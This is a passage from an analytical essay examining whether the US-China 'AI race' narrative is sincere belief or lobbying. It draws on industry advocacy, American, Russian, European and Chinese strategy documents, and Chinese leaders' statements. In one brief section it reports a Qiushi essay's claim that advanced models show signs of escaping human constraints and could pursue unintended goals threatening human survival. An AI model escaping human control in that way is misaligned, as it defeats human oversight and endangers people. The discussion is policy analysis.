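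Amodei still writes that not building AI would mean losing its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume that the United States still controlled it.

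Even so, the call to slow down suggests that Amodei is not certain the first to finish would take everything and keep it, because someone certain of that would have no reason to slow down. He must think either that the American lead is long enough to give some of it up, or that finishing first with an AI nobody controls would not be a victory.

### "When the Chips are Down"

The most direct attempt to trace who spread the race narrative is *When the Chips are Down*, an April 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Its subtitle calls technology companies and their allies "power brokers" in the race between the United States and China. In an earlier paper, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and that its stronger forms come almost exclusively from the West. Evidence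 about who in America has promoted this story does not settle whether China is racing.

Liu based much of her article in Transformer on the study. Her account begins in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and runs into the spring of 2026. She draws on newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, submissions to government, campaign spending, defence contracts, the careers of officials, reporting by other news outlets, and her own interviews with specialists on China.

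At first companies cited competition with China mainly to resist regulation and to sell to the military. Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Scale AI and Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces, pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

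A different network had more influence under President Biden. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Several people from the commission and from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, then joined the government and worked on the chip export controls of October 2022. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that has close links to Anthropic, helped fund CSET and RAND. According to Liu, after ChatGPT came out, key officials became convinced that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage.

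The Trump administration still described AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, the United States wins by selling chips and software abroad. Nvidia agrees, and has called export controls "misguided".

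Officials have therefore used the same slogan to support opposite policies. Under Biden, beating China meant keeping chips from it, while under Trump it could mean selling chips to China. In Sacks's version, the winner gets a large market share, which is valuable but far less than lasting dominance over other states. So the race narrative cannot be the work of one lobby with one aim, and an official can be committed to winning the race without accepting the winner-take-all claim.

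Companies and their investors also cited competition with China to oppose state AI laws. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race on Facebook and television. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz then launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that it said would help China gain "global AI superiority".

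The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, also found industry and national security groups citing the race to argue against antitrust and privacy rules and for state support for AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168 percent more than three years earlier. The count includes everyone who lobbied on AI, even opponents of the companies, so it reflects the money and effort going into AI lobbying but does not measure how often lobbyists mentioned China.

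### How strong the evidence of influence is

Liu's account shows clearly that companies promoted the race narrative and gained from policies made in its name. Its evidence that the promotion caused the policies is weaker. Liu infers influence mostly from personal connections and the order of events. Companies ask for something, people close to them take government posts, and the government does what the companies asked. One would expect this pattern if the companies had influence, but a government that already feared China would also hire people who shared the fear and listen to companies that offered to help.

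There is some evidence that officials and politicians in Washington needed little persuading. At the hearing where Altman testified, Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said she wanted to win against China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If that is right, the companies learned which argument worked on officials and politicians who were already worried.

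According to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". Remarks to intelligence officials should be better evidence of what Altman believed than remarks to voters, but his request for money makes this one less reliable.

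The details about SB 1047 are the best evidence in the account, because they connect one company's money to a specific argument against the bill. The million-dollar donations to Trump's inauguration fund are the weakest evidence, because companies give to inaugurations for many reasons and the donors included firms that wanted different things from China policy.

Liu also discloses that *Transformer*'s primary funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. She still includes it among the organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's policy, which runs against her publication's interests and makes this part of her account somewhat more credible.

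### What profit proves

Most of the speakers stood to gain from what they asked for.

| Speaker | Request | What the speaker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | No AI safety regulation | Fewer rules for companies he invests in |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A trillion-dollar build-out | Returns for the investment fund he started soon afterwards |
| Amodei, 2024 | Chip controls and a democratic coalition | Weaker foreign competitors |
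| OpenAI, 2025 | Data centres, government customers, looser copyright | Lower costs and more sales |
| Wang, 2025 | A national effort to win the "AI war" | Defence contracts |
| Zuckerberg, 2026 | No delay to releases, fewer limits on training data | Faster launches and cheaper training |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A slower pace for the whole industry | Possibly a protected lead |

Critics have attributed both of Amodei's positions to self-interest. When he called for a slowdown, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race among companies, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead might want everyone to slow down. Karpf's main point, that the industry should not be left to police itself, holds even if Amodei is sincere. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump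 will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' appeals as overblown or self-serving.

Greed can be used to explain both an executive's talk of a race, as a way to prevent regulation, and talk of a slowdown, as a way to protect the leader. An explanation that fits whatever an executive says predicts nothing, so it is not much help in deciding what to believe. Protecting a lead is also an unlikely motive for Altman and Musk, since neither had Anthropic's lead and a real slowdown might have left both of them behind Anthropic. But their agreement required little of them at the time, and their promise to let in outside evaluators will be more convincing once the evaluators have arrived.

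A profitable claim is weak evidence that the speaker believes it, because people who don't believe it also have reason to make it. The same is true of a president's slogan. But a motive for making a claim doesn't count against the claim itself. For example, a lead in AI is no less likely to bring dominance just because Wang, who sells services to the Pentagon, says it will.

A speaker's motive also matters only when listeners have to take a claim on trust. Wang told Congress that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Anyone can check that against budgets and company accounts without having to trust Wang. A forecast that the loser of the race will lose its freedom is much harder to check, so belief in it depends more on who is making it.

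### The case for the executives

The idea of a decisive lead in AI predates the fortunes that now depend on it. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic. Jason Matheny, who helped develop the export controls, researched existential risk at Oxford before he entered government. In 2017, six years before he started xAI, Musk warned that competition between countries for AI superiority could cause a world war. Some of these people probably believed that AI would decide the future before they founded their companies, and that belief would have given them a reason to build it.

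The demand for export controls is a second point in the executives' favour, but a weaker one than it seems. A company that only wanted sales would not normally ask its government to close off the world's second-largest economy. But chip controls mainly cost the companies that sell chips, and Anthropic buys them. The controls weaken its competitors and perhaps leave it more chips to choose from. Anthropic risks annoying Nvidia, the leading supplier, and an administration whose advisers preferred to sell, but that risk is smaller than the loss Nvidia bears.

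Zuckerberg opposes restricting access to foreign open-source models, even though they compete with Meta's own. This position is harder to explain by profit, but Meta could still benefit from it. He also wants companies to be free to train their models on the outputs of others, and Meta could learn from the Chinese ones.

The executives' strongest point is that the competition exists. The best Chinese models that anyone can download are a few months behind the best American ones, and some of them are good at breaking into computers. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin disputes that there is a finish line beyond which the winner has a permanent advantage, but grants that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine". An American executive with no commercial interest could reasonably worry about it. This supports the modest claim that falling behind would be harmful,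 but not Andreessen's claim about global dominance.

### Telling belief from lobbying

Timing can help to separate the two. A belief that appears when it becomes useful is suspect, and Zuckerberg's 2018 warnings fit this pattern. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. China may have changed by 2018, but his company's needs certainly had. Better evidence would come from people whose views stayed the same after their interests changed, such as an employee who left an AI company, sold their shares and kept making the same claims.

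Another sign of whether speakers believe the argument is whether they ever draw conclusions from it that go against their own interests. OpenAI's submission used China to support every item on its list. A company that believed in the danger would sometimes conclude that it called for something less convenient, such as slower research behind tighter security. Aschenbrenner holds that a lead of months could be decisive. A company's security budget is better evidence that it believes this than its advertisements are, because anyone who does should guard the files of a leading model about as carefully as a government guards its nuclear secrets, even if researchers complain and the next model comes out late.

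Aschenbrenner's fund, which reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. This suggests that he sincerely expects a huge build-out. But the fund would profit from a build-out whether America, China or nobody wins the race, so its investments are very weak evidence of whether he believes the winner would take all.

Board minutes, planning papers and messages between executives would be better evidence than public statements. They could show whether a company makes decisions as though a single winner would take everything, or mentions China only in material written for Washington. Such papers sometimes become public through lawsuits. Documents for investors are also useful, because a company can be sued for misleading shareholders about a serious risk but usually faces no penalty for exaggerating China's ambitions to a Senate committee. If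 a company tells senators that coming second means ruin and tells investors that it expects to share a growing market with several competitors, the version for investors is probably closer to what it believes.

Some executives would pass all these tests and still be wrong. People who spend years building a technology, among colleagues who think it will decide the fate of the world, can easily come to believe this sincerely. Governments hear the claim mostly from such people, because they know the most about the systems and can afford lobbyists. An official who wants a second opinion on whether a lead in AI could disarm a nuclear power would do better to ask an expert on nuclear-armed submarines than another AI executive.

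## How American, Russian and European strategy documents describe the stakes

In October 2019, less than five months after saying that a monopolist in AI would rule the world, President Putin signed the decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), which approved a national strategy running to 2030. The strategy aimed to get Russia into "the group of world leaders" in AI, a much smaller goal than monopoly and one that several countries could achieve at once.

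Russia's AI strategy says that Russian AI should take "a significant share of the global market". It warns that without competitive AI, Russia would "lag behind economically and technologically", a much milder outcome than foreign rule. It describes AGI as a hard scientific problem whose solution might do both good and harm, and does not present it as a route to power over other states. It also lists "reasonable thrift" as a basic principle, meaning that officials should adapt existing measures first. That would be a strange principle for a government that expected the leader in AI to rule everyone else, although Russia may have had little money to spend.

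The strategy came closest to a winner-take-all claim in its discussion of companies. It warned that a few leading firms were trying to secure "dominance" and "lasting competitive advantages" by putting up barriers against everyone else. On this account, the lead lasts because the leaders block the followers, not because the technology itself favours whoever is ahead. The winner-take-all outcome is therefore at least partly self-fulfilling, since firms that expect it put up the barriers that help produce it.

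Putin approved a revised strategy in February 2024, after sanctions had cut Russia off from the best chips. The new version reflects Russia's worry about keeping up. It sets numerical targets for 2030, such as about 15,500 AI graduates a year, and lists restrictions by "unfriendly" states among the country's difficulties.

### One technology among several

American officials have disagreed about how special AI is. Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in 2018. Its *Final Report* (2021) opens by saying that the race for AI supremacy is "not like the space race to the moon" and that even electricity is not a good comparison. Schmidt and Work's introduction to the report, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, calls AI "part of a broader global technology competition".

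Four years later the Trump administration adopted the comparison with the space race that the commission had rejected. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) said that the United States and its allies had to win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The space race is an awkward precedent for a winner-take-all claim, because the Soviet Union launched the first space station less than two years after losing the race to the moon.

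The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called AI an "era-defining technology", but grouped it with earlier technologies that American security agencies had mastered, including submarines, radar and satellite navigation. Each gave the United States an edge for a time, and rivals eventually acquired all of them.

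The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, was the least consistent. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its 2024 report, treated AI as one of four key technologies, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced batteries. It judged the two countries "neck-and-neck" overall, with China clearly ahead in batteries and the United States ahead in most of what AI requires. Yet the commission's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, and it proposed nothing comparable for any other technology in the chapter.

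In its recommendation, the commission doesn't explain what the first country to build AGI would gain. It also defines AGI inconsistently, first as systems "as good as or better than" people at all kinds of thinking, then as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first description fits a very capable colleague, while the second is close to superintelligence. Advocates of a crash programme would have to specify which they want to build, because the argument that a small lead becomes dominance depends mostly on the second.

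On the day the proposal appeared, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for it "threadbare". The commission's chapter contains plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI, including China's 2017 plan to do so by 2030. But this does not establish that China is racing to AGI, which is a different aim.

European governments mostly discuss AI in terms of economic growth and independence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 commits the EU to becoming "a global leader" in AI while stressing competitiveness. The British government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, is mainly about growth and better public services. Clifford wanted Britain to make AI as well as buy it, and recommended a twentyfold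 increase in public computing power for research by 2030. Like the Russians in 2019, the Europeans aimed to be one of several leaders, whereas the American documents describe a contest for first place.

### How long a lead would last

The politicians did not say in their slogans how long the winner's advantage would last. The strategy documents could not avoid the question, because they had to justify continued government spending. Most of them describe a lead that would disappear without constant work.

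Schmidt and Work wrote that AI was "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", and would not stay in the hands of superpowers. If so, a country can lead in AI for a while without preventing others from developing it. They called the $40 billion they wanted for research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions more in federal spending.

The Biden White House memorandum expressed more concern. It said that the United States had "benefited from a head start", but that its competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon spend more on research than American companies could match without government help. It also said foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to acquire and use the results of American research.

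The Trump White House made the largest claim, but its wording was inconsistent about whether the United States already had dominance in AI. The introduction to its AI Action Plan begins by describing the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance". Later in the same paragraph, it credits Trump with an order calling for the country to "retain dominance". That order, from January 2025, aimed to "sustain and enhance" American dominance, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. Either "dominance" here means something modest, such as having the best companies, or the drafters used the word loosely.

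In a later passage on testing models for security risks, the plan assumes a short American lead. It says the dangers of the most advanced American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". Because this undercuts the plan's claim of dominance, it is probably better evidence of what officials believed than the introduction is. It also agrees with the measured lags, which are a matter of months.

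Only the USCC described a very long advantage, writing that whichever country secured a lead in key technologies would "tip the balance of power in its favor" and enjoy economic benefits "far into the 21st century". But this claim covers several technologies together, and a balance of power can tip without one side losing everything. The comparison with the Manhattan Project doesn't suggest a permanent lead either, since China had its own atomic bomb by 1964, according to the same chapter.

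### Who the rival is

Schmidt and Work named China as the competitor America had to beat, calling it "an AI peer in many areas". They also wanted the United States to "race together with partners" on projects such as finding vaccines. The USCC named China too, as expected given that its whole mandate concerns China.

The other American documents do not name China in their opening sections. The Biden White House's 2024 memorandum refers there only to "strategic competitors", and the introduction to the Trump White House's 2025 plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, mentions "our competitors" without naming any. The plan does name China in its measures, which direct officials to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The White House web page for the plan also contrasts China's rapidly expanding electricity grid with American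 capacity that has "stagnated since the 1970s".

Leaving out China's name probably did little to reassure Beijing, since Chinese officials would easily recognize their country as the unnamed competitor in AI. The omission may have made the documents easier to defend at diplomatic meetings, and the memorandum could deal with particular adversaries in its classified annex.

The European and British governments both named the United States and China as the countries ahead of them. The Trump White House wrote that "the United States and its allies" had to win the race, as if they would share the prize. But if the leader took everything, an American victory would leave Europe among the losers, however friendly the United States was. The American documents don't address this problem. European officials seem to expect an outcome between sharing the prize and losing everything, in which they can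 get good AI but have to buy it from companies they don't control.

### What losing would mean

The 2021 commission worried above all that losing would leave the United States unable to defend itself. Schmidt and Work expected states, criminals and terrorists to use AI in cyberattacks and small drones, and thought the country could not stop such attacks without using AI itself. They also feared that China's use of AI for surveillance would strengthen authoritarian governments elsewhere.

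The 2025 plan treats the loss of customers as at least as serious a danger. It says that failing to export American chips, models and standards to friendly countries would be an "unforced error" that would make those countries "turn to our rivals". It calls for an "enduring" global alliance built on American technology, which is close to David Sacks's definition of winning. Such an alliance would also give Washington some power over its members.

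The table sets out how each government or commission described the stakes.

| Document | AI's importance | The lead | Named rival | Cost of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Central to a wider technology contest | Needs constant investment | China | Weak defences; stronger authoritarian states |
| Biden White House, 2024 | "Era-defining" | A head start that others may close | None in the opening policy sections | Harm to national security, and to human rights abroad |
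| USCC, 2024 | One of four key technologies, but the only one with a crash programme | Benefits last "far into the 21st century" | China | Weaker deterrence in the Pacific; a shift in world power |
| Trump White House, 2025 | An industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance | Something to "achieve and maintain" | China, in the measures | Allies come to depend on rivals' technology |
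| President of the Russian Federation, 2019 | Useful throughout the economy | "Lasting" for dominant companies | None | Economic and technological backwardness |
| European Commission, 2025 | A source of competitiveness | Others have it | United States and China, as countries ahead | Reliance on foreign infrastructure |
| British government, 2025 | A source of growth | Others have it | United States and China, as countries ahead | Falling behind |

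Nobody in the last column expects the loser to surrender or come under foreign rule. Trump comes closest to a winner-take-all claim in the quotation at the front of the 2025 plan, where he calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The three officials who signed the introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, made a smaller claim. They wrote that whoever had the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", which is compatible with substantial benefits for everyone else.

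### Studies of many strategies

In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach qualitatively compared the stories about the future that China, the United States, France and Germany told in their AI policy documents. The stories had very similar structures. Each government presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, appealed to a proud national past and to international competition, and then offered its own leadership as the answer. The futures they imagined differed a great deal, in line with the countries' politics and economies.

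This suggests that talk of competition is partly a convention of strategy documents, since France and Germany used it too despite having little prospect of dominating other countries. Chinese and American readers should therefore be slow to infer unusual ambition from a passage about the global race. But the sample is small, and it predates ChatGPT and the talk of imminent AGI that followed.

Samar Fatima, Kevin Desouza and Gregory Dawson used a larger sample in *National strategic artificial intelligence plans* (2020), a content analysis of 34 countries' plans. The main themes were modernising public services and industry, managing data and algorithms, governing AI, and building skills, all of which concern preparing to use the technology. The study was not designed to measure how many of the 34 governments expected a single winner, but most of them wrote a strategy despite having no realistic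 chance of coming first.

### Many hands, money and deadlines

A strategy document has to be accepted by people who disagree with one another, whereas a president can make a winner-take-all claim without consulting anyone. The NSCAI had 15 members, and its members and staff took part in hundreds of discussions. Government departments lent it civilian and military personnel, according to NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*. All 12 members of the USCC approved its report after six hearings with 59 expert witnesses, according to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024).

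This process probably removes some but not all exaggeration, which may be why Putin's decree is so much milder than his speeches. Twelve people can still agree on a race to AGI while holding different views of what AGI is, and a unanimous vote on a report with 32 recommendations doesn't show that every member was equally keen on the first. A document like this shows only that nobody involved objected strongly enough to block it.

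Strategies also assign tasks and funding. The Biden White House addressed its memorandum to 26 officials. It gave some of them 90 days to find ways to speed up visas for people working with sensitive technologies, and others 180 days to assess the strengths and weaknesses of the American AI industry. Putin ordered his government to fund the Russian strategy in each budget from 2020 to 2030 and to report to him every year.

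Nearly all of these tasks would make sense even if there were no single winner. In almost any kind of competition, a country would want skilled immigrants, a secure supply of chips and armed forces that can use AI. Selling American technology to allies makes more sense in a long contest for customers than in a race to build a machine that would make customers irrelevant.

The USCC's AGI programme is the exception, because it aims to reach AGI first. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies. That is the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system, and it obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. A government might take such steps if it thought everything depended on winning. But the commission can only advise Congress, and according to Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan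 Project-style AI initiative*, it gave no specific investment strategies.

### What the documents leave out

People write strategies to win budgets, and this affects how they describe the rival. Congress would have little reason to fund a race if China were too far behind to catch up or too far ahead to be caught, so the most useful rival is level or just behind. American drafters have described China that way for years, calling it "an AI peer in many areas" in 2021 and "neck-and-neck" across the key technologies in 2024. These descriptions may well be accurate, but drafters seeking funding would have chosen them even if they were not.

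When the NSCAI approved its report, one member said, "To win in AI, we need more money," according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The commissioners included senior figures from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, all of which sell cloud computing, and the report called for shared access to cloud computing across the country. Two commissioners, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. That was proper, but the industry was still well represented in the group responsible for the other chapters and the general account of the stakes.

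The USCC had a similar overlap. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), one of its commissioners in 2024 was Jacob Helberg, a major Trump donor who had founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings together technology companies and the defence establishment. Helberg may have thought an AGI programme was vital to the country, but the forum's members would also have been natural candidates for its contracts.

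Documents can also give a misleading picture of what an industry wants. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its forthcoming plan in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest that China should have access to leading American AI hardware, Phenomenal World reports. Within months, Nvidia's Jensen Huang personally persuaded Trump to let the company sell one of its chips there, arguing that it was better for China to depend on American designs.

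Secret papers are the most likely to show what officials believe. The 2024 memorandum has a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, and the 2025 plan calls for regular comparisons of how far American and foreign security agencies have adopted the technology. Researchers would still need to check even these papers against what their writers were requesting, because security agencies also want bigger budgets.

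## Whether Chinese leaders describe the same prize

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the country's best-known goal for AI in July 2017, six weeks before Putin spoke in Yaroslavl. The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and match the best in some areas by 2025. By 2030 China was to lead in theory, technology and applications and become the world's main centre of AI innovation.

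People in Washington often cite the 2030 goal as proof of a race, and some of the plan's wording supports them. The plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and calls for China to build a first-mover advantage. One of its main tasks is to link civilian and military work on AI.

The plan's numerical targets are commercial, however. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026) puts the Chinese industry above 1 trillion yuan in 2025. If both figures count the same kinds of company, China met the target five years early, and no country gained world dominance as a result.

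A government can want to be first in an industry without thinking that second place is worthless. China, for example, builds more ships than any other country, but South Korea still builds many. The State Council did not claim in 2017 that first place in AI would last or bring power over everyone else.

### Xi and "AI Plus"

Xi Jinping has talked about AI as a competition since at least October 2018, when he told a Politburo study session that developing AI quickly would help China win the initiative in global science and technology. He also wanted China to hold the "commanding heights" of the core technologies. Winning the initiative doesn't imply a permanent victory, because a country can lose it and win it back later.

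At another Politburo session in April 2025, Xi told his colleagues to face up to the gaps in China's AI, rely on Chinese technology and concentrate on applications. The focus on applications matches "AI Plus", a policy that Premier Li Qiang introduced in March 2024 to get AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In August 2025 the State Council set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

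A rival cannot beat China to a target like 90 percent use, because reaching it is worth just as much to China if Americans reach 95 percent. A government that expected everything to depend on who built superintelligence first would have little reason to use scarce chips for hospital appointments. But wide use brings in money for research, and AI Plus also covers scientific research, so the policy doesn't rule out an attempt to reach AGI.

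Xi kept the same emphasis in November 2026, when China hosted the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. He told business leaders that China was a "super-sized innovation testing ground", with farm robots, self-driving vehicles and delivery drones (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*). The next day he called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged "the broad application of AI" (Xi, 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). He was unlikely to tell his guests about any plan to dominate them, so the speeches are better evidence of what China was promoting than of what it feared.

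Chinese scholars see an advantage in this approach. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) suggests that Washington now worries less about a Chinese OpenAI than about a different Chinese path to an AI industry. On this view, China could be first to use AI throughout its economy even if it is not first to build the most powerful model. That would still be a race, but both countries could do well in it.

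### Sharing AI and selling it

China has repeatedly objected to monopoly in its proposals for governing AI internationally. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He presented an action plan and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

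According to *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), Xi announced the creation of that organisation at the same conference a year later. China founded it with 28 other countries.

The objection to monopoly resembles Putin's in 2017, and it also implies that somebody might get one. Zhang Xiaoru, a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, wrote in July 2026 that a few developed countries were using every means to build technical barriers and keep their monopoly. On this account, the leading countries stay ahead by locking others out. Russia's 2019 strategy described dominant companies in the same way. This complaint about exclusion from chips, markets and rule-making is very different from expecting one country to disarm the rest.

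Zhang calls open-source AI the common wealth of humanity, and also reports that weekly use of Chinese models had overtaken that of American ones since February on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models. This is close to David Sacks's idea of winning, with China in place of the United States. Both governments want the world to build on their technology, so market share is one prize they both describe.

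Chinese companies let anyone download some of their best models. This would be reckless if they or their government expected a lead of a few months to determine the world's future. But a follower gives up less by sharing its models than a leader would, and the Chinese government could end the practice as soon as a Chinese model took the lead.

### Human control and the *Qiushi* essay

In the autumn of 2026 Xi began to press Trump directly about the dangers of AI. At the White House on September 24 he said AI development should be "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The meeting was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

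Xi repeated the point in Shenzhen on November 19, saying the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua covered AI in one sentence, between telephone fraud and Taiwan. That placement doesn't suggest that Xi thought AI would decide which country survived.

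Three days before that meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on its website that went much further. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an author signing as Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. The website ran the passage again in a shorter article on November 27, which suggests that its editors stood by it.

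The essay therefore contradicts the winner-take-all claim, since no country would win. But Qing Yuan also accepts that an intelligence explosion could happen, which is the first step in Aschenbrenner's argument for racing. A Chinese official who agrees that one could happen might conclude that nobody should cause it or, if more confident, that China should be first.

Qing Yuan takes the first view and wants countries to cooperate. A companion article on the journal's website calls on governments to stop thinking of AI as a tool or weapon against rivals. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These are sensible places to build trust but an odd first response to a threat to human survival. Either the author thinks nothing bolder is possible yet, or the warning about survival matters less in Chinese policy than its wording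 suggests.

Some of this fear had already appeared in the Chinese press. In February 2026 a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about the dangers of superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview under the words "Better slow than sorry". The editors described "tech giants and research institutes across the world" as racing to AGI, without mentioning countries.

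Other Chinese writers have distrusted this kind of warning. A commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, describes American talk of "existential risks" as a way of making Silicon Valley's companies look like essential partners in controlling the danger. It also describes China's own slogan, that AI safety is "a global public good", as a narrative that challenges Western dominance.

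### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* gives the fullest argument that China is not in the race Americans describe. It disputes the strong version of the race narrative, in which China is racing the United States to superintelligence and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance over other countries. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

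Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes what Americans say about China's intentions. In another passage, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he still finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Someone could therefore share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence and agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh about China.

Most of the evidence is that China has not acted as one would expect of a country in such a race. Rendall and colleagues note the absence of the secrecy and tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also find that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

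Investment also suggests that Chinese leaders don't see AI as a winner-take-all race. According to Stanford figures cited by Fudan University, private investment in AI in the United States is about 23 times China's, and the gap is still growing. This appears to contradict Alexandr Wang's claim that China was spending more. The figures exclude government spending, which might explain some of the difference, but a state that thought second place meant ruin would presumably try hard to close a gap of that size.

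China has also been slow to buy American chips when it could. In May 2026, around ten Chinese companies each had permission from Washington to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Trump said China had held back because "they want to develop their own". Fudan University gives other reasons too: the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering, and Washington wanted a share of the revenue.

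A government that believed a few months would decide everything would probably have accepted those terms. Beijing's caution is consistent with preparing for decades of competition, in which dependence on a rival's chips is the greater danger. It could also mean that China wants to reach AGI but expects it to take longer than Aschenbrenner does.

People who cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument tend to forget that even if Americans invented the narrative, the Chinese government may have adopted it since. Amadori and colleagues quoted the chapter in 2025, before the *Qiushi* essay and AI's rapid progress in the summer of 2026. Chinese aims may have changed since then.

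### The case that China is racing

Chinese military writers have long expected AI to change war. In 2017, the analyst Elsa Kania described Chinese strategists who foresaw a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. She quoted Liu Guozhi, then head of science and technology for China's top military body, warning that those who did not disrupt others would be disrupted themselves. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon.

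Liu's warning comes closest of these texts to a winner-take-all claim. Yet most of this writing concerns drones, targeting and faster command, where an army might gain the kind of advantage that Fearon thinks possible. Officers in any country have reason to predict a revolution that requires new equipment. But Qing Yuan fears the speed of command that AI allows, and warns that an algorithm's error could quickly escalate a conflict.

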